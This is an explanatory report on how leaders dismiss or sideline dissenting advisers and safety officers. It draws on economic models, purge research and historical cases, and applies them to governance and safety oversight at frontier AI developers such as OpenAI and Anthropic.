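# Removing dissenting advisers and safety officers: how leaders do it, and what protects such people in AI developers

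## What is meant by removing dissenters to gain control?

Removing dissenters to gain control means that an organisation's leader weakens the checks on their power by dismissing or sidelining people who can object to the leader's decisions, refuse to carry them out, report them to outsiders or block them. The issue arises wherever one person runs an organisation that also employs people to tell that person no, such as an army with legal officers or a nuclear plant with safety inspectors. In the 2020s it has also arisen at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ staff to check whether a new model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon, and the findings can delay a release that the chief executive wants.

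In this report, a dissenter is anyone inside an organisation, or attached to it, who objects through their work to its leader's course of action. Some dissenters are independent advisers, who advise a leader but don't depend on that leader for their position. Others are safety officers, meaning anyone whose job is to find, report or stop dangers that the organisation creates, whatever their title. Removal means ending a dissenter's time in their post, whether by dismissing them, forcing them to resign, letting their contract run out or abolishing the post. Sidelining leaves them in post but takes away information, staff, budget, access or authority.

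Retaliation is narrower than removing dissenters because it covers only harm that an employer does to someone for raising a concern. A new chief executive who clears out the audit department in the first week, before any auditor has complained, has not retaliated against anyone. The definition of removing dissenters still covers this case because the chief executive has removed people who could have objected.

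Most advisers and safety officers leave for reasons unrelated to a leader's attempt to gain control. A company may dismiss a safety tester because her tests are unreliable, and if it hires a better tester with the same powers, the check on the chief executive grows stronger. Dismissal for misconduct is also ordinary if the company applies the rule to everyone, which can be tested by comparing how it treated a colleague who broke the same rule but agreed with the leader. Reorganisations are harder to classify. Fast-growing companies often reorganise teams, and this does not weaken the check if someone in the new structure still has the old duty, with its staff and reporting line to the board.

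People also resign by choice, for money, out of tiredness or in protest. A resignation counts as a removal only if the leader forced it, but this is harder to judge when the post always had little influence. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI notes that some staff have left AI companies after finding that they could not affect the company's direction. Nobody dismissed them, and whether anybody sidelined them depends on how much influence they had before.

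### Who appoints and dismisses whom

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors. The board hires, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive picks the other senior officers (the heads of finance, law, security and so on), and those officers hire and dismiss the staff. A warning about the chief executive therefore has to reach the board through people whose jobs the chief executive controls.

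Large companies try to address this with internal audit, a team that checks how the company manages its risks and reports directly to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) recommended such teams for AI work and observed that medium-sized research labs usually had none. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argued for them at length but warned that senior management can capture the auditors. Little seems to have changed by the end of 2025. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found little evidence that independent checks at frontier developers extended beyond narrow technical questions to company governance.

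OpenAI's central safety body is the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for severe risks, this group reads the test results for each major new model, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, picks the chair and makes the final decision on release. The leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Above the chief executive, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. These rules may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

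Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this form alone does not make directors answerable to anyone except stockholders. The company therefore created a trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, to choose directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that in October 2026 the trust filled four of the board's seven seats, common shareholders filled two, and investors with preferred shares filled one.

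Anthropic's proposed share structure for its stock-market listing keeps the trust's right to elect and remove a majority of directors. It also gives the seven co-founders jointly 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to act through the directors it elects. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing leaves the trust weaker than this suggests, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

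Outside evaluators, who test models or inspect safety practices under an agreement with the company, are not on this ladder. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz welcomed these agreements but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Neither company's chief executive can fire METR's employees, but both companies choose their evaluators, so a chief executive can decline to have them back.

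### Four kinds of power to object

A person's title is a poor guide to what a leader gains by removing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published safety rules, gives the Emirati company G42 half marks for having people who can challenge management, because it has a "Frontier AI Governance Board". The board's four members are all company officers, including the general counsel. It is better to ask whether a person can advise, withhold a sign-off, report outside the company, or dismiss the leader.

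Most people who object can only advise. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a design for a hypothetical US government programme to build AI that matches humans at every kind of thinking. It describes the four physicists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee on the atomic bomb. They were not full members, and their recommendations were not binding. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is also advisory.

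A leader who can overrule an adviser might still remove them, partly to avoid a record of having ignored their advice. OpenAI undertakes to document its advisory group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of what the group recommended, so directors and staff can find out if a chief executive released a model against its advice. If the adviser is removed beforehand, there is no such advice to document.

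Leaders must also respond to some advice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends a staff member's technical objection to a panel of three, ideally from outside that person's chain of command, and the staff member can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a resolution mechanism, as distinct from a reporting mechanism, which makes leaders aware of an objection but requires little else of them. A leader who removes an adviser entitled to a response avoids having to explain a decision to them.

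A person whose approval is required can hold up a decision by withholding it. Toyota gives this power to all its production-line workers, who can pull a cord to stop the line if they suspect a fault. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar system for AI. Any member of the technical staff could halt a model's training, more senior people would have to approve a longer halt, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve moving a model to its next stage. One objection is that someone could feign concern to sabotage the work. Her fallback is to let staff request a pause and require others to review the request quickly.

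Existing developers offer their staff much less. Brookings' venture capitalist doubts that any single employee could stop a release, though he thinks that scarce researchers have great influence when they act together. Where someone's sign-off is required, removing that person can give the leader control of the decision. But leaving the post vacant doesn't help if the rules still require a signature, so the leader needs either a more willing successor or a change in the rules.

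People have the power to report outside if they can lawfully take what they know to a regulator, a legislature or the public. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies, report to Congress as well as to their agencies. Yet the president or the agency head appoints, supervises and removes them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* explains.

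Outside evaluators' power to report their findings depends on their contracts. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs the company's approval to publish, so for now it is closer to an adviser. A leader who removes someone who can report gains control over what outsiders learn and when. Cutting off that person's access early works better than dismissal, because a dismissed person leaves with everything they already know.

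Directors can dismiss the leader, and whoever elects the directors can do so indirectly. Removing directors protects the leader's job. It also weakens everyone else's power to object, since an adviser's memo or an auditor's finding matters much more if it reaches people who could act on it. A chief executive usually has no right to dismiss a director and has to go through shareholders or pressure the director to resign.

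A vacancy can shift control of a board, whether or not anyone intended it to. In October 2026, one of the four seats that Anthropic's trust fills was empty. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others until the trust filled the seat.

### Three invented cases

Suppose that a head of safety sends a confidential test report to a friend at a rival company, two months after writing a memo that opposed a release. Her employer confirms the leak from its logs and dismisses her for breaking its rules. The leak may still be a pretext rather than the real reason for the dismissal. Perhaps three other people leaked that year and kept their jobs, but outsiders can rarely see the records that would show this. They have a better chance of finding out what happened next. If the company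 appoints a successor within weeks, with the same staff and access to the board, the check she provided is barely weakened, even if the chief executive was glad to see her go. But if the company releases the disputed model while her post is empty, it does so without that check, whether or not the dismissal was fair.

In another company, thirty people test models for dangerous abilities under one head, who reports to the board. The chief executive moves them into the product groups, reasonably arguing that testers should work beside the people who build the models. All thirty keep their jobs and salaries, but the company has still lost a check, because each tester now answers to a manager whose launch date depends on the result, and no one puts the results together for the board anymore.

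The same details matter in a real dispute at OpenAI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved senior members to other teams. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. If so, OpenAI still has a single line of responsibility for these risks, which the invented company lacks. How independent that line is depends on whom Jain reports to. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president at the time.

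In the third case, an outside adviser on a one-year contract delivers a critical report in March, and the company does not renew the contract when it ends in June. The company makes no announcement and gives no reason, so there is no explanation to check against the facts. By contrast, a US president who wants to remove an inspector general must give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale", according to the University of Virginia's Karsh Institute. Someone can then check whether that rationale is true.

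When a leader controls renewal, as OpenAI's chief executive does for the Safety Advisory Group, short terms make it easy to remove someone quietly by not renewing them. The trustees of Anthropic's trust also serve one-year terms, but loops notes that the trustees choose who serves next, so a chief executive could not remove one just by waiting for the year to end.

### Judging intent and effect separately

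Intent is hard to observe because the evidence is in private conversations and messages that outsiders seldom see, and because motives can be mixed. A chief executive can sincerely think an officer is bad at the job partly because that officer keeps saying no. The loss of a check leaves more public evidence, such as changes in whether the post exists, who holds it, whom that person reports to, who can dismiss them, and whether they can see test results, delay a release or publish.

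Whether leaders meant to weaken a check is a separate question from whether they did weaken it, and confusing the two leads to mistakes. Someone who infers a purge from a weakened check will accuse leaders who were only clumsy, while someone satisfied by an innocent explanation will assume the check still works because nobody meant to break it. The two questions also call for different remedies. Intent matters most to the person who lost the job and to any court that hears their claim. If the check was weakened, the board can refill the post or restore the reporting line without deciding whether anyone acted in bad faith.

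The effects of a removal are also not always clear. Abolishing a check that existed only on paper removes no real constraint. But a dismissal can weaken a check that looks intact, if the successor has the same title, budget and access but has learned from the predecessor's dismissal not to use them.

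## Why would a leader remove people who give useful warnings?

Many leaders don't value the people who warn them, even though ignoring a good warning can lead to a mistake bad enough to remove them from power. Economists have two main explanations. People who are good at recognising danger may also be good at recognising when to desert the leader. Leaders also often reward agreement, sometimes without meaning to, so anyone who keeps disagreeing seems bad at their job.

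### Why an able subordinate is a threat

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin developed the first explanation in a 2011 paper about dictators and their viziers, the chief ministers of sultans. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) gives a simpler version with a ruler, a lieutenant and an enemy.

The ruler picks a lieutenant whose competence he knows. An enemy then appears, and the lieutenant judges whether it is strong or weak. The enemy offers him a reward for changing sides, which he collects only if the ruler falls. A weak enemy always loses, and a strong enemy wins only if the lieutenant changes sides. If he changes sides and the ruler survives, the ruler punishes him.

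Competence here means the probability that the lieutenant recognises a weak enemy as weak (he never mistakes a strong enemy for a weak one). An incompetent lieutenant raises many false alarms, so the ruler wastes money defending himself against people who had no chance of success.

A competent lieutenant who thinks the enemy is strong is probably right, so he can expect to end up on the winning side if he switches. An incompetent lieutenant who thinks the same can't rely on his own judgement, so he stays loyal in case this is another false alarm and the ruler punishes him for joining a hopeless plot.

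Let θ be the probability that the enemy is weak, λ the lieutenant's competence and c the punishment for a failed betrayal. A lieutenant who thinks the enemy is strong changes sides if the reward is larger than

c × (1 − λ) × θ / (1 − θ)

so a smaller reward is enough to buy a more competent lieutenant.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Half of all enemies are weak, the punishment is 10, and the reward is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10. The ruler can choose an able lieutenant, who recognises 90% of weak enemies, or a less able one, who recognises 20%.

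| | Able lieutenant | Less able lieutenant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he is right when he thinks the enemy is strong | 91% | 56% |
| Reward above which he changes sides | 1 | 8 |
| Chance per challenge of a false alarm | 5% | 40% |
| Chance per challenge that the ruler falls | 45% | 10% |

Over 100 challenges, the able lieutenant would spare the ruler 35 false alarms but give him 35 more chances of losing power. If losing power is worse than a single false alarm, as it almost always is, the ruler should therefore choose the less able man.

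Now suppose the ruler is more secure, and nine in ten enemies are weak. The able lieutenant changes sides only for a reward above 9, and the ruler who employs him falls in 1% of challenges. The less able lieutenant never changes sides, but he raises a false alarm in 72% of challenges, compared with 9% for the able one. The ruler should choose the able lieutenant unless losing power is worse than 63 false alarms. So rulers have most reason to prefer loyal but less able lieutenants when strong enemies are common and losing power means prison or death.

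A contract can't solve the problem, because an overthrown ruler can't punish the person who betrayed him. In business, courts enforce contracts no matter who is in charge, but Egorov and Sonin think that the trade-off exists there too. They speculate that Richard Fuld, who ran the bank Lehman Brothers, may have surrounded himself with loyalists because Goldman Sachs's board members had ousted their chief executive, Jon Corzine, in 1999.

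*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the model's two authors, calls it a "toy model", too rough for precise estimates. The model also applies to safety officers only by analogy, because its lieutenant warns the ruler about enemies, not about the ruler's own mistakes. Someone who can tell a real hazard from a false alarm probably also knows when a complaint to the board would succeed. A chief executive might fear that person more than a colleague who complains about everything. But a chief executive who loses a fight with the board usually leaves with money and doesn't go to prison, so he has much less reason than a dictator to choose loyal subordinates over able ones.

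Some of the evidence from China fits the model. Egorov and Sonin's survey cites Bai and Zhou (2019), who found that mediocre substitutes replaced the most competent members of the elite during the Cultural Revolution. It also cites Mattingly (2022), who studied 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found that leaders favoured loyal officers over combat-experienced ones when their worries shifted from foreign to domestic threats. Neither study isolates the effect of a leader's fear of betrayal. Able people were also prominent, so the Cultural Revolution might have targeted them anyway, and officers with combat experience aren't always the most competent. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) provide a counterexample from after Mao, when the Communist Party avoided the trade-off by rotating officials between jobs and promoting them within the party.

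The trade-off can also get worse over time. In a dynamic version of the model, Egorov and Sonin show that repression makes a successful challenge less likely but makes losing power worse for the ruler. The ruler then cares even more about loyalty, and ends up with subordinates who can't stop a disastrous decision.

Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a newer model in which the lieutenant can seize power. In this model, an inept ruler does best with no lieutenant at all. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years, had no regular deputy and often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers pick someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A very able ruler can risk appointing a very able deputy. Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk, who relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his presidency of Turkey. If this is right, the choice depends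 on the leader's own ability as well as the number of enemies, and an insecure leader may prefer a vacancy to a mediocre appointee.

### How bosses teach people to agree

Leaders can also lose useful warnings without removing anyone. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes a model in which a sensible attempt to make employees work hard leads them to tell the boss what the boss already thinks. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains how the model works.

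Suppose a manager wants to know how likely a new part is to fail, and guesses 2%. An engineer can get a better estimate by working at it, but nobody will ever learn the true figure, so she can judge his answer only by comparing it with hers. Rewarding him for being close to her guess encourages him to work, because careful answers tend to be closer to the truth than careless ones, and therefore closer to her guess too. But if he knows her guess and finds 10%, it also encourages him to report something nearer 2%.

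The manager in this story rewards agreement because she has no other way to check the work, not because she is vain or enjoys flattery. This makes warnings about rare disasters especially vulnerable, since years without an accident are compatible with both estimates.

Prendergast's manager can get honest answers by giving up performance pay, but then the engineer has less reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute this trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*. They show that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get her both honest answers and hard work.

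Under such a contract, an engineer who finds a failure rate of 10% could report it to the manager and lose nothing. But he has to trust the company to honour the contract, which is harder if the manager can dismiss him and give some other reason.

Competition between employees can make things worse. Nyman and Cummins show in *Yes Men in Tournaments* that people competing for the same prize may agree too much with what their superiors already believe. Remedies in the paper's 2007 version include having a committee evaluate employees, so that each supervisor's opinion counts for less. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) expect firms to respond to biased supervisors by tying pay less closely to performance and by following bureaucratic rules. Such rules and flat salaries might therefore suit a safety team better than bonuses that its boss controls.

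These results are theoretical and concern pay more than dismissal, but the reasoning is easy to extend to dismissal. Once most of the staff report close to 2%, the engineer who reports 10% looks careless. The manager may sincerely believe she is dismissing a bad engineer, and his colleagues' reports will support that belief.

### What dissent adds and what it costs

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) explain in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* why leaders should sometimes choose independent-minded deputies. In their model, a decision maker chooses a project and an implementer carries it out. Each has a favourite project, and the implementer works harder on a project he likes or expects to succeed.

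Imagine a chief executive who likes project A and a head of engineering who likes project B. If the evidence favours B, she knows he would work on A half-heartedly, which gives her another reason to follow the evidence. If she chooses A despite the risk of his reluctance, he can infer that the evidence for A is probably strong. A deputy who shared her tastes would learn much less from her choice, since she might have picked A whatever the evidence. Landier and colleagues called the engineer's reluctance "passive resistance" in a 2005 draft.

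The disadvantage is that when A is the better project, the engineer has to build something he doesn't like, and he does it less well than an enthusiast would. According to *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, this disadvantage can be worth accepting when information is useful and uncertainty is high, even if the decision maker controls hiring. That suggests using like-minded teams for routine work and allowing for more disagreement where nobody yet understands the risks.

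The two models give different advice mainly because Egorov and Sonin's lieutenant can help to overthrow the ruler, whereas the engineer can deliberately work slowly but can't take the chief executive's job. A leader can therefore be right to fear a dissenter whom the organisation needs, and removing that person then protects the leader but harms everyone else.

Some evidence suggests that independent executives are good for companies. Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013), in *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*, looked at the share of top executives who had joined a firm before its current chief executive took over, and so didn't owe that person their jobs. Firms with a smaller share were less profitable, and their shareholders earned less after large acquisitions. The result held when the researchers accounted for board independence. But a struggling firm may hire a new chief executive to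 replace the old team, in which case the poor performance came first.

### When leaders purge

Insecure leaders may have most to fear from able subordinates, but *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) argues that they purge when the danger of a coup is low. Rivals who see a purge begin know that they will soon be weaker, so those who can strike back have a reason to do it immediately. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad, and the army arrested Sharif within 17 hours.

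In Sudduth's two-period model, the best time for a leader to purge rivals is when they are weak but likely to recover. Suppose they have a 20% chance of winning a coup today and would have a 50% chance next year if he left them alone. He can safely weaken them until next year's chance is also 20%, because they would then gain nothing by striking now. He will do so unless the purge itself would harm him too much. If their chances are instead 50% today and 20% next year, they should strike at once whatever he does, so a purge gains him nothing.

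To test this, Sudduth used news reports and country histories to record when 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries removed or demoted rivals in the armed forces and security services. Her data cover 3,200 leader-years (one leader in office for one year) from 1969 to 2003, and purges happened in 320 of them.

She looked first at leaders who had come to power in a coup. Such a leader has just shown that he has many armed supporters, so potential plotters expect to lose. In their first few years, these leaders were less likely to fall to another coup than leaders who had come to power in other ways. They were also more likely to purge, with about three times the odds of other leaders in the first year by her main estimates. The difference faded after about six years. She still found a difference when she left out purges of people tied to the previous government, so those purges don't fully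 explain it.

Sudduth then compared each country with itself over time. Leaders purged more when the estimated coup risk was below the country's usual level, and were more likely to remove senior officers at such times.

It is less clear how much this reveals about dissenters. Sudduth counted a removal as a purge if the officer was popular enough to be a threat, was a suspected plotter, or had criticised the leader's policies. For example, Algeria's president Chadli Benjedid dismissed senior officers in 1988 who opposed his economic reforms. But the results don't separate critics from suspected plotters, and leaders may remove the two groups at different times.

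The data also have weaknesses. Sudduth left out dismissals for incompetence, but she had to judge leaders' motives from published accounts, so she would have missed any purge that a leader successfully disguised as such a dismissal. She also dropped ten countries, including North Korea and East Germany, because she had too little information about them, and purges there may have followed another pattern. Finally, the coup risk is an estimate based partly on factors that could influence purges directly, such as whether the regime has a political party.

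In Cuttner's model (*Frenemies*, 2021), a leader gains more by defeating a powerful rival but is less likely to succeed. When a fight's outcome is very uncertain, weak leaders may gamble on a purge, while strong leaders avoid one to protect their advantage. Cuttner therefore warns against treating a purge as a sign that the leader is strong.

Later research has followed individuals instead of counting purge years. Edward Goldring and Austin Matthews, in *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (2023), studied members of the inner circle in 16 authoritarian regimes between 1922 and 2020. Leaders were more likely to purge members of the regime's first generation, who had their own connections and didn't owe their positions entirely to the leader. Leaders also tended to imprison these people, which kept them from organising opposition and provoked their allies less than an execution might. The sample is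 small, and it leaves out able people whom leaders never let into the inner circle.

These datasets include no company leaders, but Sudduth's argument about timing could apply wherever rivals can remove a leader, including by a board vote. A chief executive who has just won a boardroom fight would have an unusually good opportunity to remove the remaining critics, because the other directors have seen the challengers lose. Models of coalitions address how many directors and staff the chief executive needs to do this.

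### What organisations lose

Stalin's purge of the Red Army is the best-known example of a leader destroying expertise he needed. In June 1937, his secret police shot Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, a leading advocate of tank warfare, on false charges of conspiring with Germany. By the end of 1938, Stalin had removed three of the army's five marshals and 13 of its 15 army commanders. Using Soviet personnel records, the historian Roger Reese counted about 34,000 officers discharged in 1937 and 1938. About 11,500 of them had returned by 1940.

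The Soviet army attacked Finland in November 1939 and performed terribly. About 127,000 of its soldiers died or went missing, compared with roughly 26,000 Finnish dead. Stalin then replaced his defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, an old ally who had helped carry out the purge.

The army was also growing very fast, from about 1.5 million men in 1937 to about 5 million by mid-1941, and Reese argues that this growth did more than the purge to leave it short of trained officers. Even after the purge, Soviet troops under Georgy Zhukov defeated a Japanese force in Mongolia in August 1939. Comparing the army before and after 1937 can't separate the effects of lost experience from those of rapid growth or of the fear that the purge left among the survivors. Choosing this case also introduces selection bias, because it is famous partly for the disasters that followed, and nobody finds out how much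 a purge has weakened an army that never goes to war.

A study of US banks gives a better comparison, although it concerns the standing of risk officers, not their dismissal. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined about 70 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1995 to 2010. They scored the strength of each company's risk management using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was.

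Companies with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns for shareholders. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. But these results may reflect a bank's caution rather than its risk officer's influence, since cautious banks both appoint powerful risk officers and make safer loans. Pay is also an ambiguous measure of independence, since a chief executive can use a large salary to buy a risk officer's agreement. The study suggests that sidelining risk officers harms banks, but it doesn't show how much safer a bank would become by promoting its risk officer.

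### How Marshall's removals differed from a purge

Large-scale dismissals can also improve an organisation. When General George Marshall became the US Army's chief of staff in September 1939, many of its officers were too old or unfit to command in a modern war. He obtained a law that made it easier to retire them, and a board led by his predecessor, Malin Craig, reviewed their records. Thomas Ricks, in *The Generals* (2012), reports Marshall's estimate that he forced out at least 600 officers before the United States entered the Second World War.

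The board judged officers by their age, health and performance, and Marshall replaced them with people who could do the job better. These facts distinguish the removals from a purge more than the numbers do. Marshall also wanted the new people to argue with him. Omar Bradley, who worked on his staff and later commanded US troops in Europe, recalled Marshall complaining that his aides hadn't disagreed with anything he had done all week. In 1938, Marshall had himself told President Roosevelt that he disagreed with a plan to build aircraft without enough crews and support, and Roosevelt still gave him the army's top job the following year.

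Removal was also less final under Marshall. Ricks found that the army relieved 16 of the 155 generals who commanded its divisions in combat during the war, and some of them later received another division. An officer who expects a second chance has less reason to hide bad news than one who expects to be executed.

The evidence for Marshall's success has its own selection problem. Much of it comes from Marshall and officers he promoted, while the officers he retired had no chance to show how they would have performed. The United States also won the war for many reasons besides the quality of its generals.

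One of Marshall's removals looks more like the removal of a dissenter. Major General John Herr, the chief of cavalry, fought hard against giving up the army's horses for tanks. Marshall's reorganisation in March 1942 abolished Herr's post, but it also abolished the equivalent posts for the infantry, field artillery and coast artillery, whether or not their holders had opposed him.

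## Whose cooperation does a removal need?

General Marshall could not abolish the cavalry chief's post on his own authority. President Roosevelt had to sign an executive order, staff officers had to draw up the new structure, and a new command had to take over the cavalry's work. Other leaders who remove dissenters also depend on the people around them, but often need them only to keep quiet.

### Who can stop a removal, and when

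Suppose a chief executive wants to dismiss her head of safety. If the company's rules require board approval, she needs a majority of the directors to vote for the dismissal first. She can lobby them one by one, or wait for a vacancy and bring in a friendlier director. She can also avoid a vote by sidelining him instead, for example by restricting his access to test results, since boards seldom vote on such access.

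Other people then have to carry out the order. A lawyer checks the grounds, a personnel manager writes the letter and an administrator closes the dismissed person's accounts. Any of them can stall, and the lawyer can warn that the dismissal is illegal, which may stop it. But most companies have several people who can do each of these jobs, so a single refusal usually delays the dismissal by only a few hours or days.

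If releases need the head of safety's approval, a leader who removes the head of safety also needs a willing replacement. Qualified candidates could stop the leader by all turning the job down, but that is hard to arrange, because they may not know each other and the leader needs only one to accept. Someone might accept for good reasons, such as fear of who would get the job otherwise.

A leader can remove an adviser or safety officer without his colleagues' approval, but she needs them to keep working. They can stop her by threatening to leave together, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. The threat is weaker if she can easily replace them, including with AI systems.

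Finally, she needs outside backers, such as investors, large customers and governments, to keep supplying money, contracts and permits. They tend to hear about a dismissal after it happens, so they are better placed to make her reverse it than to prevent it.

A director whose vote the leader needs can block the dismissal by doing nothing, but colleagues and investors have to act to stop it, and probably have to act together. A leader who can choose between methods will therefore prefer one that succeeds if other people do nothing.

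### Why insiders protect each other

People may defend a colleague they dislike because they expect to be removed next. Egorov and Sonin studied this with another economist, Daron Acemoglu, in *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (2007). They ask who would survive in a group whose members can expel each other.

Each member of the group has a known amount of power, which might come from soldiers, money or votes. In the simplest version, a coalition can expel everyone else if it has more than half of the group's total power. Expelled members lose their power for good. Everyone wants to stay, and those who stay divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each wants the others who stay to have as little power as possible. Nobody can make a binding promise, so people who cooperate in one expulsion can turn on each other afterwards.

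A ruling coalition has to be strong enough to defeat its opponents. It also has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group inside it can gain by breaking away and taking over.

If three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two can expel the third, but the stronger of the remaining two could then expel the weaker.

| Who joins forces | Their power against the third person's | What happens next |
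|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 9 against 3 | 5 expels 4 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 against 4 | 5 expels 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 against 5 | 4 expels 3 |

In every pair, the weaker person foresees this and refuses to join, so all three stay. The person with a power of 3 is safe even if both of the others dislike him.

If a fourth person with a power of 10 joins the group, the original three can expel him because they have 12 between them. They can do so safely because none of them could then expel the other two. The newcomer might try to save himself by offering an alliance to the members with powers of 4 and 5. They should refuse, because they have only 9 between them and he could expel them both once the third member had gone. The strongest person therefore has to leave. Acemoglu and colleagues, who give both examples, conclude that power can make someone too dangerous to keep.

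By the same arithmetic, a minor appointment can make a removal possible. Suppose the person with a power of 4 leads the original three and wants to get rid of the 5. The 3 won't help, since he would be next. But if the leader brings in someone with a power of 2, the three of them have 9 against 5. Once the 5 is gone, the leader can't overpower the other two combined, so both can safely join him. A chief executive might get similar help from a co-opted director, one who joined the board after the chief executive took office.

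The results also depend on the voting rule, and tougher rules don't always protect the weakest member. If expulsion requires 60% of the power instead of a bare majority, the 4 and the 5 can safely expel the 3, because the 5 would then have only 56% of the remaining power and couldn't expel the 4. Similarly, on a three-member board where every director has one vote, two directors can safely remove the third because neither can outvote the other afterwards.

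The model's results depend most on the assumption that promises aren't binding. This fits dictatorships fairly well. In June 1957, Marshal Georgy Zhukov helped the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, survive an attempt by most of the party's ruling council to oust him, and four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov as defence minister. Companies, however, can make contracts that courts will enforce, and this might make dissenters less safe. If the 5 could sign a binding promise never to expel the 4, the two could safely remove the 3.

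In other respects, the model makes removal look too easy. A dismissed safety officer still has expertise and knowledge of the company, and can take them to a competitor or, where the law allows, to a regulator. The model also assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone else is and that the stronger side always wins without losing anything. A chief executive who isn't sure how many researchers would leave with the head of safety has a reason for caution that the model omits.

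### Why supporters need to find out together

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, all players can see who is expelling whom. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) examines what happens when players can't see this.

In his model, a ruler collects an island's revenue and occasionally has to fight a challenger. He needs captains to fight for him and promises to pay them afterwards. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money. No court can make him pay, so the captains' only recourse is to stop supporting him.

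This weapon is weak if each captain knows only about his own dealings with the ruler, because the ruler can then cheat one captain and lose only that captain's support. Myerson's remedy is a "court", a place where the ruler's main supporters regularly meet and would all learn if he had wronged any one of them. An unexpected absence can alert the others even if nobody complains.

Learning about the betrayal may still not be enough. In Myerson's numerical example, taking the model's unit of time as a year, the ruler collects 90 a year and faces a challenger every five years on average. He and his rivals each have 30 captains, so he wins half his battles. Each captain needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, which leaves the ruler 15 a year. This is worth 100 to him after allowing for the risk of defeat and the lower value of future income.

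Now suppose he pays nobody and the captains all find out. If they can only refuse to fight in the next battle, he keeps the full 90 a year until a challenger arrives. That is worth 360, so he will cheat them, and they have no reason to trust him in the first place. If they can overthrow him immediately, cheating is worth nothing, so he pays. Myerson calls the first group a weak court and the second a strong one.

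Without a strong court, the ruler in this example can't recruit any captains. He is therefore better off with a court that can depose him, at least while he is still looking for supporters. The same might be true of an AI company's founder who needs scarce researchers and wants them to believe promises about safety. But the founder has less reason to accept such a check once the company is established. Myerson points out that a leader who can always recruit freely has no reason to reward old supporters, so the court also has to watch over recruitment.

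The captains in Myerson's model are defending their pay, and they might not defend a critic. Myerson notes that a leader's court of supporters may not mind if he cheats people they see as outsiders. Engineers who think of the safety team as an obstacle might see its dismissal as none of their business. But supporters can enforce a formal rule if they would see breaking it as a betrayal of themselves, which is more likely if the leader kept proclaiming the rule while recruiting them. A published safety commitment could therefore carry some weight with staff who joined because of it, even if no court of law would enforce it.

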